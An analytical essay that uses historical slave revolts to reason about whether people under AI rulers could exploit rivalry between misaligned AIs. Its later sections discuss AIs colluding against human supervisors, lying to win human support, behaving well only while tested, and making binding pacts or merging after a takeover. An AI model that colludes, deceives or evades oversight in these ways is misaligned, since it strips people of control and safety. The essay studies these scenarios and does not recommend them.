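Spartacus and about seventy other gladiators broke out of a training school at Capua in 73 BC. Tens of thousands of slaves joined them, and for two years they beat one Roman army after another. Rome's best troops were abroad. Pompey was in Spain fighting the followers of Sertorius, a Roman general who had set up his own government there, and another army was in Asia Minor fighting King Mithridates of Pontus. But neither enemy was near enough to help the slaves. Crassus destroyed the rebels with a much larger army in 71 BC, just as Pompey was returning, and crucified 6,000 prisoners along the road to Rome.

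Some fifteen years before Spartacus, both sides in Rome's first war with Mithridates offered slaves in Asia Minor their freedom. Vujčić notes that Mithridates promised freedom to the slaves of Romans and Italians in Asia if they killed their masters. When Ephesus turned against him, it freed its public slaves, partly to gain recruits and partly to act before he could make them the same offer.

The revolt of the Zanj lasted much longer. The Zanj were mostly East Africans whose owners made them clear salt crust from farmland in the marshes of southern Iraq. They rose in 869 under Ali ibn Muhammad, a free man who claimed descent from the Prophet's family. The Abbasid caliphate, the empire that ruled Iraq, was in the ninth year of a struggle in which the caliphs' Turkish guards installed and killed one caliph after another. The rebels built a capital, minted coins and in 871 sacked Basra, one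 of the empire's major ports.

The struggle at court had ended the year before, when a new caliph took the throne and his brother al-Muwaffaq began to bring the army under control. But al-Muwaffaq had other enemies, including a warlord from eastern Iran who marched on Baghdad in 876. Al-Muwaffaq turned his main force on the Zanj only in 879, and took about four years to defeat them. He also offered pardons and pay to rebels who changed sides, and many accepted. The dates fit the view that division protected the revolt, since it began at the height of the turmoil and ended once the empire had one commander with no greater enemy to fight. The marshes must also have helped, since their canals and reeds made it hard for cavalry to reach the rebels, and would have done so under united masters too.

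Palmares, a group of runaway settlements in northeastern Brazil, had a similar history. *From Rebellion to Revolution* traces its growth to the seventeenth-century war between the Dutch and the Portuguese, who were too busy fighting each other to destroy it. After the Dutch left in 1654, the Portuguese attacked it repeatedly. In 1678 the chief of Palmares agreed to a treaty that recognized his people's freedom but obliged them to return runaways. Younger leaders killed him and fought on, and a Portuguese coalition destroyed Palmares in 1695.

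In all three cases, the masters' other wars gave the rebels time, but the rebels lost once the masters sent a strong enough force. The rebels in Saint-Domingue nearly lost the same way in 1802.

### The Caribbean

Genovese calls the Caribbean "one grand theater of recurring warfare." Britain and France alone were at war for nearly half the years between 1689 and 1815, so a revolt there was quite likely to happen in wartime even if it was unrelated to the war.

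A large revolt broke out in Jamaica in 1760, during one of these wars, and France did nothing for the rebels. According to Anti-Slavery International's *Resistance and rebellions in the Caribbean* (2005), 60 whites and 400 rebels died in months of fighting, and the authorities executed another 100 slaves afterward.

*Slaves and ‘Free Coloureds’ in the French Islands of the Caribbean Resist* (Gott, 2020) describes risings in 1795 that did have French support, in Grenada, St. Vincent and St. Lucia, all of which Britain held or claimed. The one in Grenada united French officials, free men of color and thousands of slaves, and led to a year of intense fighting. Although these rebels had foreign backing and Britain was also fighting a world war, the rebels lost because Britain could send a large army by sea and France could not.

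In Berbice, a Dutch colony in what is now Guyana, by contrast, no war or civil strife divided the masters. The revolt there began in February 1763 and lasted eighteen months. The rebels quickly took most of the colony. Their leader, Coffij, wrote to the governor proposing to divide it between them, and the governor kept writing back while he waited for help. Neighboring colonies, including British ones, sent help, and after six months the Dutch began a massive counteroffensive.

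The rebels had their own divisions. *Opting Out*, by the historian Marjoleine Kars in Commonplace, draws on the interrogations of some 900 people, about a third of the adult slaves. Many, perhaps most, had supported neither side. They hid behind their plantations when the rebels came, then returned home after the rebels left. The rebel leaders came mainly from one West African region, forced others to join them, and put some back to work on the sugar estates. Berbice shows how far a large, sudden revolt could get against united masters. But those masters could wait for reinforcements, and the rebels had nobody else to turn to.

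Troop numbers may explain some of the apparent effect of division. Jamaica's slaves knew much about events in Saint-Domingue, and some on the north coast apparently planned a rebellion for Christmas 1791, but it did not happen. Evidence from the Spanish Caribbean also suggests that strong garrisons deterred revolts. War could draw soldiers away from an island or bring more in, so a colony at war was not always weakly guarded.

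Slaves could also be wrong about their masters' divisions. According to *From Rebellion to Revolution*, false reports set off revolts as readily as true ones. Slaves rose in Tortola in 1790 and Barbados in 1816 on a rumor of emancipation by London, much like the one in Martinique in 1789. Rebels who relied on help from London, however, needed the rumor to be true.

In Jamaica in 1831, the rumor had a real quarrel behind it. Parliament had begun to debate immediate abolition that April. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831*, an article from 1968, describes how the planters responded with public meetings, where speakers called for armed revolt against Britain and talked openly of getting help from the United States. Newspapers printed the speeches. The island had about 30,000 whites and ten times as many slaves, many of whom were already organized through their Baptist congregations. On 22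 December, according to Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*, the governor issued a proclamation denying that freedom was coming by the end of the year. Slaves in the western parishes revolted five days later.

The planters and the British army put their quarrel aside at once. Richard Gott (2020) records in *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery* that the authorities declared martial law on 30 December. The British commander promised mercy to everyone but the ringleaders, and his troops and the militia soon put down the revolt. Yet the rebellion and the brutality of the reprisals strengthened the case for abolition, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. The defeated revolt helped to end slavery because the masters' government was already divided over whether it should continue.

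### North America

Slaves in North America often chose to revolt when whites were at odds. Egerton (2018), in *Slave Resistance*, finds no other pattern in their revolts and plots. Three attempts that fit this pattern all failed. The Stono rebels rose as Britain and Spain were going to war. Gabriel, a Virginia blacksmith, planned to march on Richmond during the bitter election of 1800. Denmark Vesey, a free black carpenter in Charleston, had read about the congressional debates over slavery in Missouri and hoped that northerners would be slow to help the South.

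Some of these pairings are rather loose. The Missouri debates were an unarmed dispute in Congress. Egerton connects Gabriel's plot with the election, whereas *From Rebellion to Revolution*, as one reviewer summarizes it, connects the plot with the undeclared naval war between the United States and France. If elections, debates and wars all count as divisions, a historian can find one in nearly any year. White southerners also had a large armed majority and the federal army behind them, and no side in these disputes wanted the slaves' help.

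In the American Revolution, one side sought the help of slaves. In November 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to rebels' slaves who would bear arms for the king. He needed soldiers and had very few. Dunmore owned slaves himself, and his offer did not cover the slaves of loyal masters. Perhaps 800 to 2,000 people reached him. Smallpox killed hundreds, and he had only about 300 with him when he left Virginia in the summer of 1776. His offer also drove many hesitant planters to the rebel side.

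Thousands more slaves escaped to the British as the war went on, and about 3,000 black refugees sailed from New York to Nova Scotia when it ended. Egerton points out that as many women as men ran away in these years. He also argues that the war made a great slave revolt less likely, because the people bold enough to lead one had left to join the British. Division among rulers could therefore free some slaves while weakening the resistance of those who stayed.

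The Civil War had much larger effects. Of the roughly four million people enslaved in 1860, about half a million reached Union lines. By Egerton's figures, 180,000 African Americans served in the Union forces, and most of them came from slave states. There was no general uprising. A few slaves plotted near Natchez, Mississippi, in 1861, but older slaves advised people to wait for the northern army.

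The Union did not go to war to free slaves, and at first some of its officers sent runaways back to their owners. As the war went on, the Union took runaways in, then declared the slaves in rebel territory free, and then enlisted them. The Confederacy had threatened to execute the Union's black soldiers as rebels, but in March 1865 it voted to enlist slaves itself, far too late to change the outcome. Egerton regards the black soldiers as part of the largest slave rebellion in the country's history. That is fair if rebellion includes escaping and enlisting, but their victory also depended on an army of about two million men, most of them white.

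### Masters who made terms and masters who closed ranks

Some slaves won concessions from united masters. Maroons, people who had escaped and formed their own communities, signed treaties with the British in Jamaica in 1739 and with the Dutch in Surinam in the 1760s. Genovese thinks colonial governments made peace only once they were convinced they could not win. Fear of a rival may have helped the maroons in Jamaica, where officials had warned London in 1730–31 that Spain was planning an invasion with black support. But the mountains and the maroons' skill at fighting in them probably mattered more.

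The treaties freed only the maroons. In return for their land and liberty, they agreed to send back new runaways and help put down slave revolts. Graham's *A Descent into Hellshire* describes three parties of Jamaican maroons helping planters drive runaways out of the Hellshire Hills in 1819, eighty years after the treaties. When a new revolt broke out in Surinam in 1772, the treaty maroons stayed out of it. The Dutch freed about 300 slaves to fight for them and held on until troops arrived from Europe. Genovese thinks that if the maroons had joined the revolt, Surinam might have become an early Saint-Domingue.

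An ancient story from the island of Chios describes much the same bargain. Drimacus, the leader of a band of runaways in the mountains, agrees to limit his raids and to return any slave who fled without good reason. Historians disagree about whether he existed.

Slaveholders could also cooperate across borders when a revolt frightened them. In 1733 slaves took over most of the Danish island of St. John, and the Danes would probably have lost it without help from French troops from Martinique. In 1776 the sugar planters of Jamaica and Barbados shared many of the mainland colonists' complaints but did not join their revolution, at least partly because they relied on British soldiers to protect them from their slaves.

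Jamaica's planters had already drawn together after the revolt of 1760. Burnard argues in *Violence in Jamaica* that before the revolt they got little practical help from the colony's institutions and relied on their own extreme violence. Afterward they strengthened those institutions and, according to History News Network, made whiteness the main qualification for civil rights. This united whites at the expense of free people of color. A similar policy in Saint-Domingue created the split that badly harmed its masters.

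Masters' efforts to stay united also make the historical record harder to interpret. If masters avoided quarrels where they most feared a revolt, open divisions would be more common where slaves were weaker. Simply comparing revolts under divided and united masters would then understate how much division helped slaves. There is also a bias in the other direction, because slaves who thought they had a chance only while their masters were fighting each other would have waited for a war, so the best-prepared revolts would have come in wartime.

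### Why successes alone prove little

| Revolt or war | Masters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attica, about 135 BC | United | Quick defeat |
| Messenia, 370–369 BC | Under invasion by Thebes | Lasting freedom |
| Spartacus, 73–71 BC | Armies away, partly in a civil war | Defeat |
| Zanj, 869–883 | Divided, later reunited | Defeat after 14 years |
| Jamaican maroons, to 1739 | United, but wary of Spain | Freedom for the maroons only |
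| Jamaica, 1760 | At war with France | Defeat |
| Berbice, 1763–64 | United | Defeat |
| Grenada, 1795–96 | At war with France, which backed the rebels | Defeat |
| Jamaica, 1831–32 | Quarreling with London, united against the revolt | Defeat, then abolition by law |
| American Civil War | Divided by war | Abolition |

Defeats under divided masters are common in this table, although it contains only well-known cases and nobody should calculate rates from it.

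An invented example shows why the defeats matter. Suppose that only three of 60 revolts succeeded, all under divided masters. If 50 of the 60 revolts took place under divided masters and division made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall among those 50 is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58, or 57 percent, so luck could easily explain the pattern. If only 20 of the revolts took place under divided masters, the chance is 20/60 × 19/59 × 18/58, or about 3 percent, so luck is a poor explanation.

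The evidence is even weaker if Saint-Domingue was the only success. If 20 of the 60 revolts took place under divided masters, a single success would fall among those 20 by chance a third of the time.

A proper test would need a list of all known revolts, including the small ones that failed within days. For each revolt, historians would have to record the number of troops nearby, the size of the slave population, the terrain, and whether the masters were divided, using a definition of division fixed before they looked at the outcome. To tell whether division made revolts more frequent, they would also need to know how many years masters spent divided and united without any revolt. They would have to count escapes and enlistments separately.

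The surviving records make it difficult to compare revolts under divided and united masters. BnF puts the number of armed slave rebellions in the Americas at more than a hundred, with about as many conspiracies, but some of the conspiracies may never have existed. *Reading the rebels*, a review of work on the British West Indies, discusses a plot on Nevis in 1725 to which none of the accused confessed. Masters were probably quickest to suspect a plot when they were already nervous, as they would have been in wartime, and this could make division and revolt appear linked when they were not.

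Even without such a test, the cases suggest that division often gave rebels time and sometimes led one side to offer slaves their freedom. It seldom brought victory to slaves whom no powerful party wanted as allies. In Messenia, Saint-Domingue and the American South, large populations became free during wars in which an army or a government had its own reasons to free them. No revolt described here forced united masters to free a whole population. The most rebels got from such masters was a treaty for themselves, which required them to help keep others enslaved.

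## The view that divided AI rulers would leave people openings

Slave populations rarely won their freedom unless an army or a government had its own reasons to free them. People living under AI rulers would also need a powerful party with a use for them, and on one view, rivalry among the AI systems would give one of them a reason to help. Misaligned systems from different developers would have different goals, so each would threaten the others' plans as much as people do, and probably more. An AI that feared a rival might arm people, pay them, or at least leave them alone while it dealt with the rival.

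The arguments for this view come mostly from people who were thinking about how to prevent an AI takeover, not about revolts. Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Matthew Barnett argue, in their own ways, that differences among AI systems could help prevent one. Some of their reasoning also applies after a takeover, but some works only while people are still in charge.

### Why AI systems might not side with each other

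In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably rivals anyway. The same goes for AI systems with unrelated goals, since electricity that runs one AI's factories cannot also run the other's. Each would see the other as a competitor for everything it needed, and a much stronger competitor than people.

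A contributor to the online discussion *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that misaligned AIs are, almost by definition, misaligned with one another as well as with people, because they have more or less random long-term goals and seek power to reach them.

The economist Robin Hanson has also long doubted that AIs would band together. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system to escape the checks that competition puts on them. In the discussion *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a critic compared people facing AI to horses facing people, who were far better than horses at working together. A reply that appears to be Hanson's pointed out that horses did not build humans, or bring them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse. AI systems do start out serving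 particular companies and governments, so the first conflicts might be between those organizations, with people and AIs on both sides.

The critic answered that this history would matter little once AIs were far more capable than people. The critic added that even in the 1900s, horses could have gone on strike for better conditions if they had been smart enough. People are smart enough to strike, so they would at least have something to bargain with while AI rulers depended on their labor.

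Rival AIs can have different goals without having opposite ones, which weakens the argument from rivalry. Suppose an AI values controlling everything at 1 and controlling nothing at 0, whoever else is in control. If people are about to switch off both it and a rival AI, it gets 0. If the two AIs instead defeat people and then toss a coin for control of everything, it gets 0.5 on average. Only an AI that would rather lose everything than see its rival win would refuse this deal.

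But the first AI would do equally well if it defeated the second AI and then tossed a coin with people. The arithmetic gives AIs a reason to form coalitions, but not to prefer one another as partners. A coalition of all AIs against all humans would be the natural one only if something set people apart from every AI. The AIs' similar training might do this, as might an ability to make binding commitments that people cannot join. The power to switch every AI off would also set people apart, but people would have lost most of that power in a takeover.

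AIs might also fail to cooperate even when they would gain by it. Suppose two AI rulers agree to share the world equally, so that each expects 50 percent. If one attacks without warning while the other keeps the agreement, the attacker expects 70 percent and the other 30. If both attack, the fighting destroys a fifth of what they would have shared, and each expects 40. Each AI does better by attacking whatever the other does, so they fight and end up with 40 percent instead of 50. An AI planning such an attack could use help from the people who repair its rival's substations, because they could reveal the weak points or sabotage the equipment.

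Grace gives a reason why a clever AI would want allies, though without discussing coalitions of AIs. Besides intelligence, power comes from money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and intelligence doesn't guarantee any of these. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would still need most of what a whole society provides.

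Grace also describes a future that fits this view less well, in which many AIs might have modest aims, such as directing traffic or making Walmart profitable, and never try to control everything. These AIs would have little reason to fight each other, but they would also be unlikely to seize power. AIs with unlimited ambitions have the most to fear from one another, and they would also be the most dangerous allies for people.

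### When collusion is hard to sustain

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wants people to get useful work from very capable AI systems without trusting them. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for flaws in them, and people would choose among the plans. The usual objection is that the systems would collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy" even for the most self-interested AI, and lists six relevant conditions.

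| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot can go on | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared |

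This claim is about incentives and does not require any of the systems to be well-meaning. A system that expects a plot to fail does better by reporting it. Suppose a plot needs every member to keep quiet, and each member independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so. The plot has an 86 percent chance of staying secret with three members, but only a 36 percent chance with 20. For one of the 20 deciding whether to inform, the chance that the other 19 all keep quiet is 38 percent. If it would get nothing from a failed plot, it should inform for any reward worth more than 38 percent of its share of the winnings.

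Having many members protects people only if the members decide independently and a single defector can do real damage. If the 20 are instances of one model and all reason alike, either all keep quiet or none do, and the chance that the plot stays secret returns to 95 percent. A plot may also not need everyone. If any 11 of the 20 could carry it out and the others could only stand aside, it would almost certainly go ahead.

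The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, expects 20 superintelligent systems with different goals to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Drexler thinks that anyone who rejects a promising approach because the systems would collude owes "something like a theorem." To dismiss the whole approach, a critic has to show that collusion would succeed in every arrangement, while Drexler needs only some arrangements in which it fails. Drexler also notes that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that designers can make AI systems differ on purpose.

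That is a good answer while people design the arrangements. Developers can limit what their systems tell each other, clear their memories after each task and keep them ignorant of the wider situation. AI rulers would have no such limits. They could talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know who their rivals were. There might also be only a few of them. Of Drexler's six conditions, the two most likely to still hold after a takeover are differences in history and goals, and the ability of one defector to ruin a plan. Both would depend largely on who had built the systems and how evenly power was divided.

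### How a weak party can hold the balance

Even a weak group can matter if nobody else is strong enough to rule alone. Suppose one AI has 45 percent of the world's force, a second AI has 40 percent, and people have 15 percent, and any coalition with more than half the force wins. Then no party can win alone, but any two can win together.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a party's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, counted across every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. Here the coalition always becomes a winning one when the second party joins, and each party comes second in two of the six orders. All three therefore have an index of one third, although the first AI is three times as strong as people.

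| Force of first AI, second AI and people | People's index |
|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | One third |
| 49, 49, 2 | One third |
| 55, 30, 15 | Zero |
| Two AIs acting as one with 85, people with 15 | Zero |

People's own strength hardly affects the result. Their index is the same with 2 percent of the force as with 15 percent, as long as neither AI has half. If the first AI grows to 55 percent of the force, it can win alone, and people's index falls to zero. The index also falls to zero if the AIs bind themselves to act together.

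The weakest party may be the partner that both others prefer. Suppose the first AI has 45 percent of the force, the second has 40 and people have 15, and the winners share the gains in proportion to their force. The first AI would get 45/85 of the gains, or 53 percent, by joining the second, but 45/60, or 75 percent, by joining people. The second AI would get 47 percent with the first and 73 percent with people. People would get 25 percent with the first AI and 27 percent with the second, so people and the second AI would be each other's first choice. But if the split of force were 49, 49 and 2, people would get only 2/51 of the gains, about 4 percent, even though either AI would need their help to outmatch the other.

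The example leaves out a lot. Calculating the index means counting all orders as equally likely, which assumes that no coalition is more natural than another. If the two AIs always turned to each other first, people would never make the difference. In war, unlike in voting, a side with 55 percent of the force may lose, or may win only after the world is ruined. It may also break its promises to its allies afterward, as the British did with free people of color in Saint-Domingue.

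The 15 percent in the example is also force that people can add to either side, and workers under AI rulers might have very little of it. But they could stop working, which would weaken any AI that relies on them. Suppose people have no force and the two AIs have 45 and 40. If a strike reduces the first AI's strength by a fifth, it falls to 36, below the second. If a strike against both reduces each by a fifth, they fall to 36 and 32, and the first keeps the same proportional lead.

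A strike could therefore tip the balance only if it hurt one AI more than the other, and if the other took advantage of it before its rival replaced the strikers. The less affected AI might welcome a strike against its rival, but a strike against both would give them a shared reason to crush it. Workers would have to keep supplying one AI with electricity while they cut off the other. That would be hard to organize on a shared grid, and hard to justify to the people who had to go on working.

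### Siding with an aligned AI

People might do better if one of the powerful AIs were aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them. If the second AI in the example were aligned, it and people would together have 55 percent of the force, enough to defeat a misaligned rival with 45. It would also have a reason to treat people well after the victory, so their safety would not depend on the war continuing. The black soldiers of Saint-Domingue, by contrast, had to worry about what each power would do once it no longer needed them.

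Alignment might not have to be perfect for people to benefit from divisions among AIs. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* predicts that partly aligned AIs will form a coalition around the interests of humanity, because those interests are the obvious thing for them to agree on. Misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them. One partly aligned AI might care too much about people's safety and another too much about their freedom, but both would want people alive. If their faults differed in this way, a compromise between them could be better for people than rule by either one.

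This case is stronger than the one for playing misaligned AIs off against each other, but it rests on a stronger assumption, that at least one powerful AI cares about people to some extent and kept its power through the takeover. An aligned AI would presumably not have helped seize power over people, so it might have come out of the takeover with less power than its rivals. It might control only the data centers and power plants that the others had failed to capture.

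People would also have to recognize the aligned faction. The critic in *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* expects AIs to win human support mainly through lies, because false promises from a very persuasive AI would work better than the truth. Every faction would then claim to be the aligned one. Rivals would have good reason to expose each other's lies, but people might be unable to tell which accusations were true. An AI's past conduct would be better evidence than its promises, particularly if it had protected people when doing so harmed its own interests.

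The critic also notes that an AI that did not care about human casualties would have more options in war. A misaligned AI could threaten a city to make an aligned one retreat. An aligned AI that people trusted would have an advantage too, because workers would report faults to it promptly and might hide spare parts from its enemies.

### What happens when the split ends

If people helped all the AIs but one to defeat that one, the critic asks, "who gets voted off the island next?" The AIs would keep gaining strength, so people would be worth less as allies in each round and eventually become a burden. The critic expects each AI faction to have human followers for a while, then dispose of them once the conflict is over.

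In the three-party example, this could happen after a single victory. If people and the second AI defeat the first, only those two parties remain, and the second AI is much stronger, so people's index falls from one third to zero. Unless the second AI is aligned, people would be better off if the first AI survived, weakened but still dangerous.

Those who expect openings reply that AIs would also fear being next. If several AIs held power, each of the weaker ones would have reason to stop any other from getting too strong, and to keep alive anyone who could help. People might then be useful for as long as the balance lasted, even if no AI cared about them. Older AIs might also worry that newer, more capable ones could treat them the way they had treated people.

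Matthew Barnett made a related point in April 2024, in a comment on the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argued that being smart gives an AI no overwhelming advantage if others are smart too, just as inventing a gun gives little power to someone whose neighbors could also have guns. In a world already full of very capable AIs, he wrote, many of them would have "an active stake" in preventing the disempowerment of people. But this argument assumes that people have not yet lost power, and Barnett treated the case where they have as a separate possibility.

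Property could give AIs such a stake. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would hesitate to steal from people, because they would be reluctant to make property in general less secure. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and that AIs could likewise respect each other's property while taking everything from people. Their reply looks stronger after a takeover, because the AI rulers would already have taken a great deal from people. If the rulers still trusted each other, robbing people would evidently not have damaged that trust.

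People could also use a split to gain something they would keep after it ended. Drexler recommends using AI systems early on to build defenses so strong that more powerful systems could do little harm later. Drexler assumes that the defenders move first and have enormous resources, but people under AI rulers would have neither advantage. They might still get weapons from one side, or learn to run a power plant without the AI's help, much as many of Leclerc's opponents had learned to fight in the armies of Spain or France.

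On this view, the best time to exploit divisions among AI rulers would be early. Some who hold it accept that AIs will eventually cooperate with one another much better than people can, but expect them to improve gradually. The first AIs to take control would then be only somewhat better at cooperating than human governments are, and they would also be the most likely to need human workers.

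## The view that AI systems would come to terms with one another

Openings for revolt close when rulers settle their quarrels, as the planters and the British army did within days in Jamaica in 1831. Some researchers expect AI rulers to settle theirs so quickly and firmly that people would never get an opening. They argue that AIs would do this even without liking or trusting one another, because fighting destroys part of what the rivals are fighting over, and because AIs could make binding promises in ways that human rulers cannot.

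In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation-states and international bodies, and better surveillance and lie detection might carry the trend further. A singleton could still contain many agents with goals of their own, as a democracy does. It could also form without conquest if some agents adopted a moral code that told them to favor anyone else who followed it. Once enough had joined and could detect cheats, the rest would have a selfish reason to join too. According to a 2020 blog post summarizing the eleventh chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, a world of several powerful AIs might still become a singleton if one AI overpowered the others after a further technological leap, or if they all signed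 a treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

"Eventually" could be a long time, though. The trend Bostrom describes took thousands of years, while people could exploit divisions among AI rulers only as long as the rulers needed workers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to unite much sooner. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also from the online supplement to their book, they compare people who set AIs against one another to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths belong to warring factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think the children would lose power once the sociopaths could take the chest. This is a plausible account of how people might lose control, but it doesn't address what the sociopaths would do afterward. Victorious allies have often quarreled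 over the spoils, and people under AI rule would be living after such a victory.

### Why rivals might prefer a deal

Thucydides thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War, in which Athens encouraged helots to desert, was Spartan fear of Athens's growing power. The essay *freeing thucydides* considers whether AI could end wars of this kind. It draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who studied why states fight even though some agreement would almost always have left both sides better off.

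Suppose two AI rulers are equally strong, and a war would cause each of them losses worth 0.1 of everything they are fighting over. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning it all, so each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives the first AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both.

Rivals can fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off than war if they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose each of two AIs thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and expects war to yield 0.6 of the disputed resources after losses from the fighting. Each will demand at least 0.6, and no split can satisfy both. States hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their strengths when they bargain, and AIs would have the same reasons to do so.

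A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose the first AI is about to finish training a better model, which will raise its chance of winning to 0.8. It will then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war and accept nothing less, leaving the second AI at most 0.3. The second AI can expect 0.4 from fighting today, so it fights. The first AI would much rather promise the second 0.4 and keep 0.6, but the second has no reason to believe that the first will keep its promise once it is strong enough to break it.

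This war would be prevented by a binding commitment, a promise that the AI making it could not later break, or could break only at a prohibitive loss to itself. The first AI could also hand over in advance something it could not take back. In this example, the transfer would have to be between a seventh and a third of the total, depending on how hard the first AI later bargained over the rest. Suitable transfers are hard to find, because a stronger AI could take back chips or land. Computing time that the rival had already used might qualify.

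Two AIs whose goals cannot both be met might still prefer a lottery to a war, but they would need a way to enforce the result. Suppose one AI would win a war nine times in ten, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die with the same odds instead. If the stronger AI loses the roll, it can still attack. The weaker AI then survives only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its chance of survival falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and it would do better to refuse the lottery.

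People's prospects depend a good deal on whether AIs can make promises that their rivals can trust. An AI that expects to fall behind and cannot trust its rival's promises has the most to gain from arming human workers or paying them to sabotage the rival's power supply. If the rival could bind itself to its promises, the weaker AI would have much less reason to recruit the workers.

Rulers have sometimes overcome their divisions by creating an authority above themselves. *freeing thucydides* gives the example of the American states, which handed control of armed force to a federal government. That arrangement broke down in 1861 and the war that followed ended slavery, so the example offers rulers limited reassurance. The essay suggests that an AI could do better because, unlike any human institution, it might follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

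### Copies of one model

Rulers who all want the same outcome need no one to enforce agreements among them. If a million instances of a model all aim to cover the Earth with as many solar panels as possible, they will agree about which outcomes are better, regardless of which instance does the work. But if each instance aims to keep itself running, the instances are rivals even though they were trained identically.

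Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work and that its owner could copy cheaply. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favor "superorganisms," groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A group whose members let themselves be switched off when no longer useful would presumably waste less effort on internal struggles.

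In the online discussion *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, a commenter imagines billions of software copies of John von Neumann running on servers around the world, and asks what would happen if they decided they should be in charge. The skeptic who opened the discussion doubts they would decide anything together, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself takes some effort, and most of the copies would probably side with the people who made them or those they worked with most closely.

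Instances of an AI system might well diverge after years of working for different armies. But whoever controls the servers can undo this by retraining one instance and replacing all the others with copies of it, a remedy that human families lack.

Exact copies also have an unusual reason to trust each other. Under the pact described earlier, two AIs each expect 50 percent of the world if both keep the pact and 40 percent if both attack, while an AI that attacks alone expects 70 percent. An instance facing its own copy can work out that the copy, in the same position, will make the same decision. Since it cannot attack alone, its choice is between 50 percent and 40 percent, and it keeps the pact.

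### Reading each other's code

AIs with different goals would need some other basis for trust. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player writes a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Suppose both AIs submit a program that keeps the pact if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise attacks. Both programs keep the pact, and each AI gets 50 percent. If one AI submits anything else, the second AI's program attacks, and the first AI gets at most 40 percent. Neither has a reason to cheat, even though they play only once and no court can punish them.

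A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would not cooperate with one that differed by a single comma. More flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky describes how two AI systems could defeat human supervisors by bargaining with each other. People ask one AI, whose hidden goal is to make paperclips, to check designs by another, whose hidden goal is to make staples. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it approves the designs, and the two have made a bargain without exchanging a message. Yudkowsky argues that people could not join such bargains because they cannot reason reliably about the code of an AI far more capable than they are.

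The idea is harder to apply to today's models. A neural network is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. No line in the file states what the model wants or when it would break a promise. The skeptic in *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could instead test a copy of its rival in simulated crises, but the copy might recognize the test and behave well until the test ended.

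An AI could also show its rival one file and run another. To rule this out, it could let the rival watch while it installed the file it had shown on new machines, gave those machines control of its power plants and weapons, and shut down the old ones. The rival would then have to do the same. This would be an enormous job for rulers whose hardware filled hundreds of data centers, and human technicians would do much of it as long as the rulers depended on human labor. Each AI would have to worry that the other had bribed the technicians.

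*freeing thucydides* concedes that every method of checking would itself need checking, but argues that rivals need only enough confidence in a deal to prefer it to the alternative. Suppose an AI expects a payoff of 0.4 from war, 0.5 from an agreement that holds, and nothing if its rival cheats. It should sign if it is at least 80 percent sure that the rival will comply, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If war were more destructive and its expected payoff fell to 0.2, 40 percent would be enough. AIs with very destructive weapons might therefore accept rather weak guarantees.

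### A jointly built successor

The programmer Wei Dai proposed a way for AIs to avoid having to trust each other for long. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which means bargaining over every contract and then enforcing it. Or they can merge, which saves those costs but leaves the owners with managers and staff who don't fully share their aims. Two AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI that wanted what they had agreed it should want. The merger would go roughly as follows:

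1. The two AIs bargain over how much weight each one's goals will have.
2. They build the successor at a site that both can watch.
3. They transfer their data centers, factories and weapons to it, perhaps a little at a time.
4. They shut themselves down.

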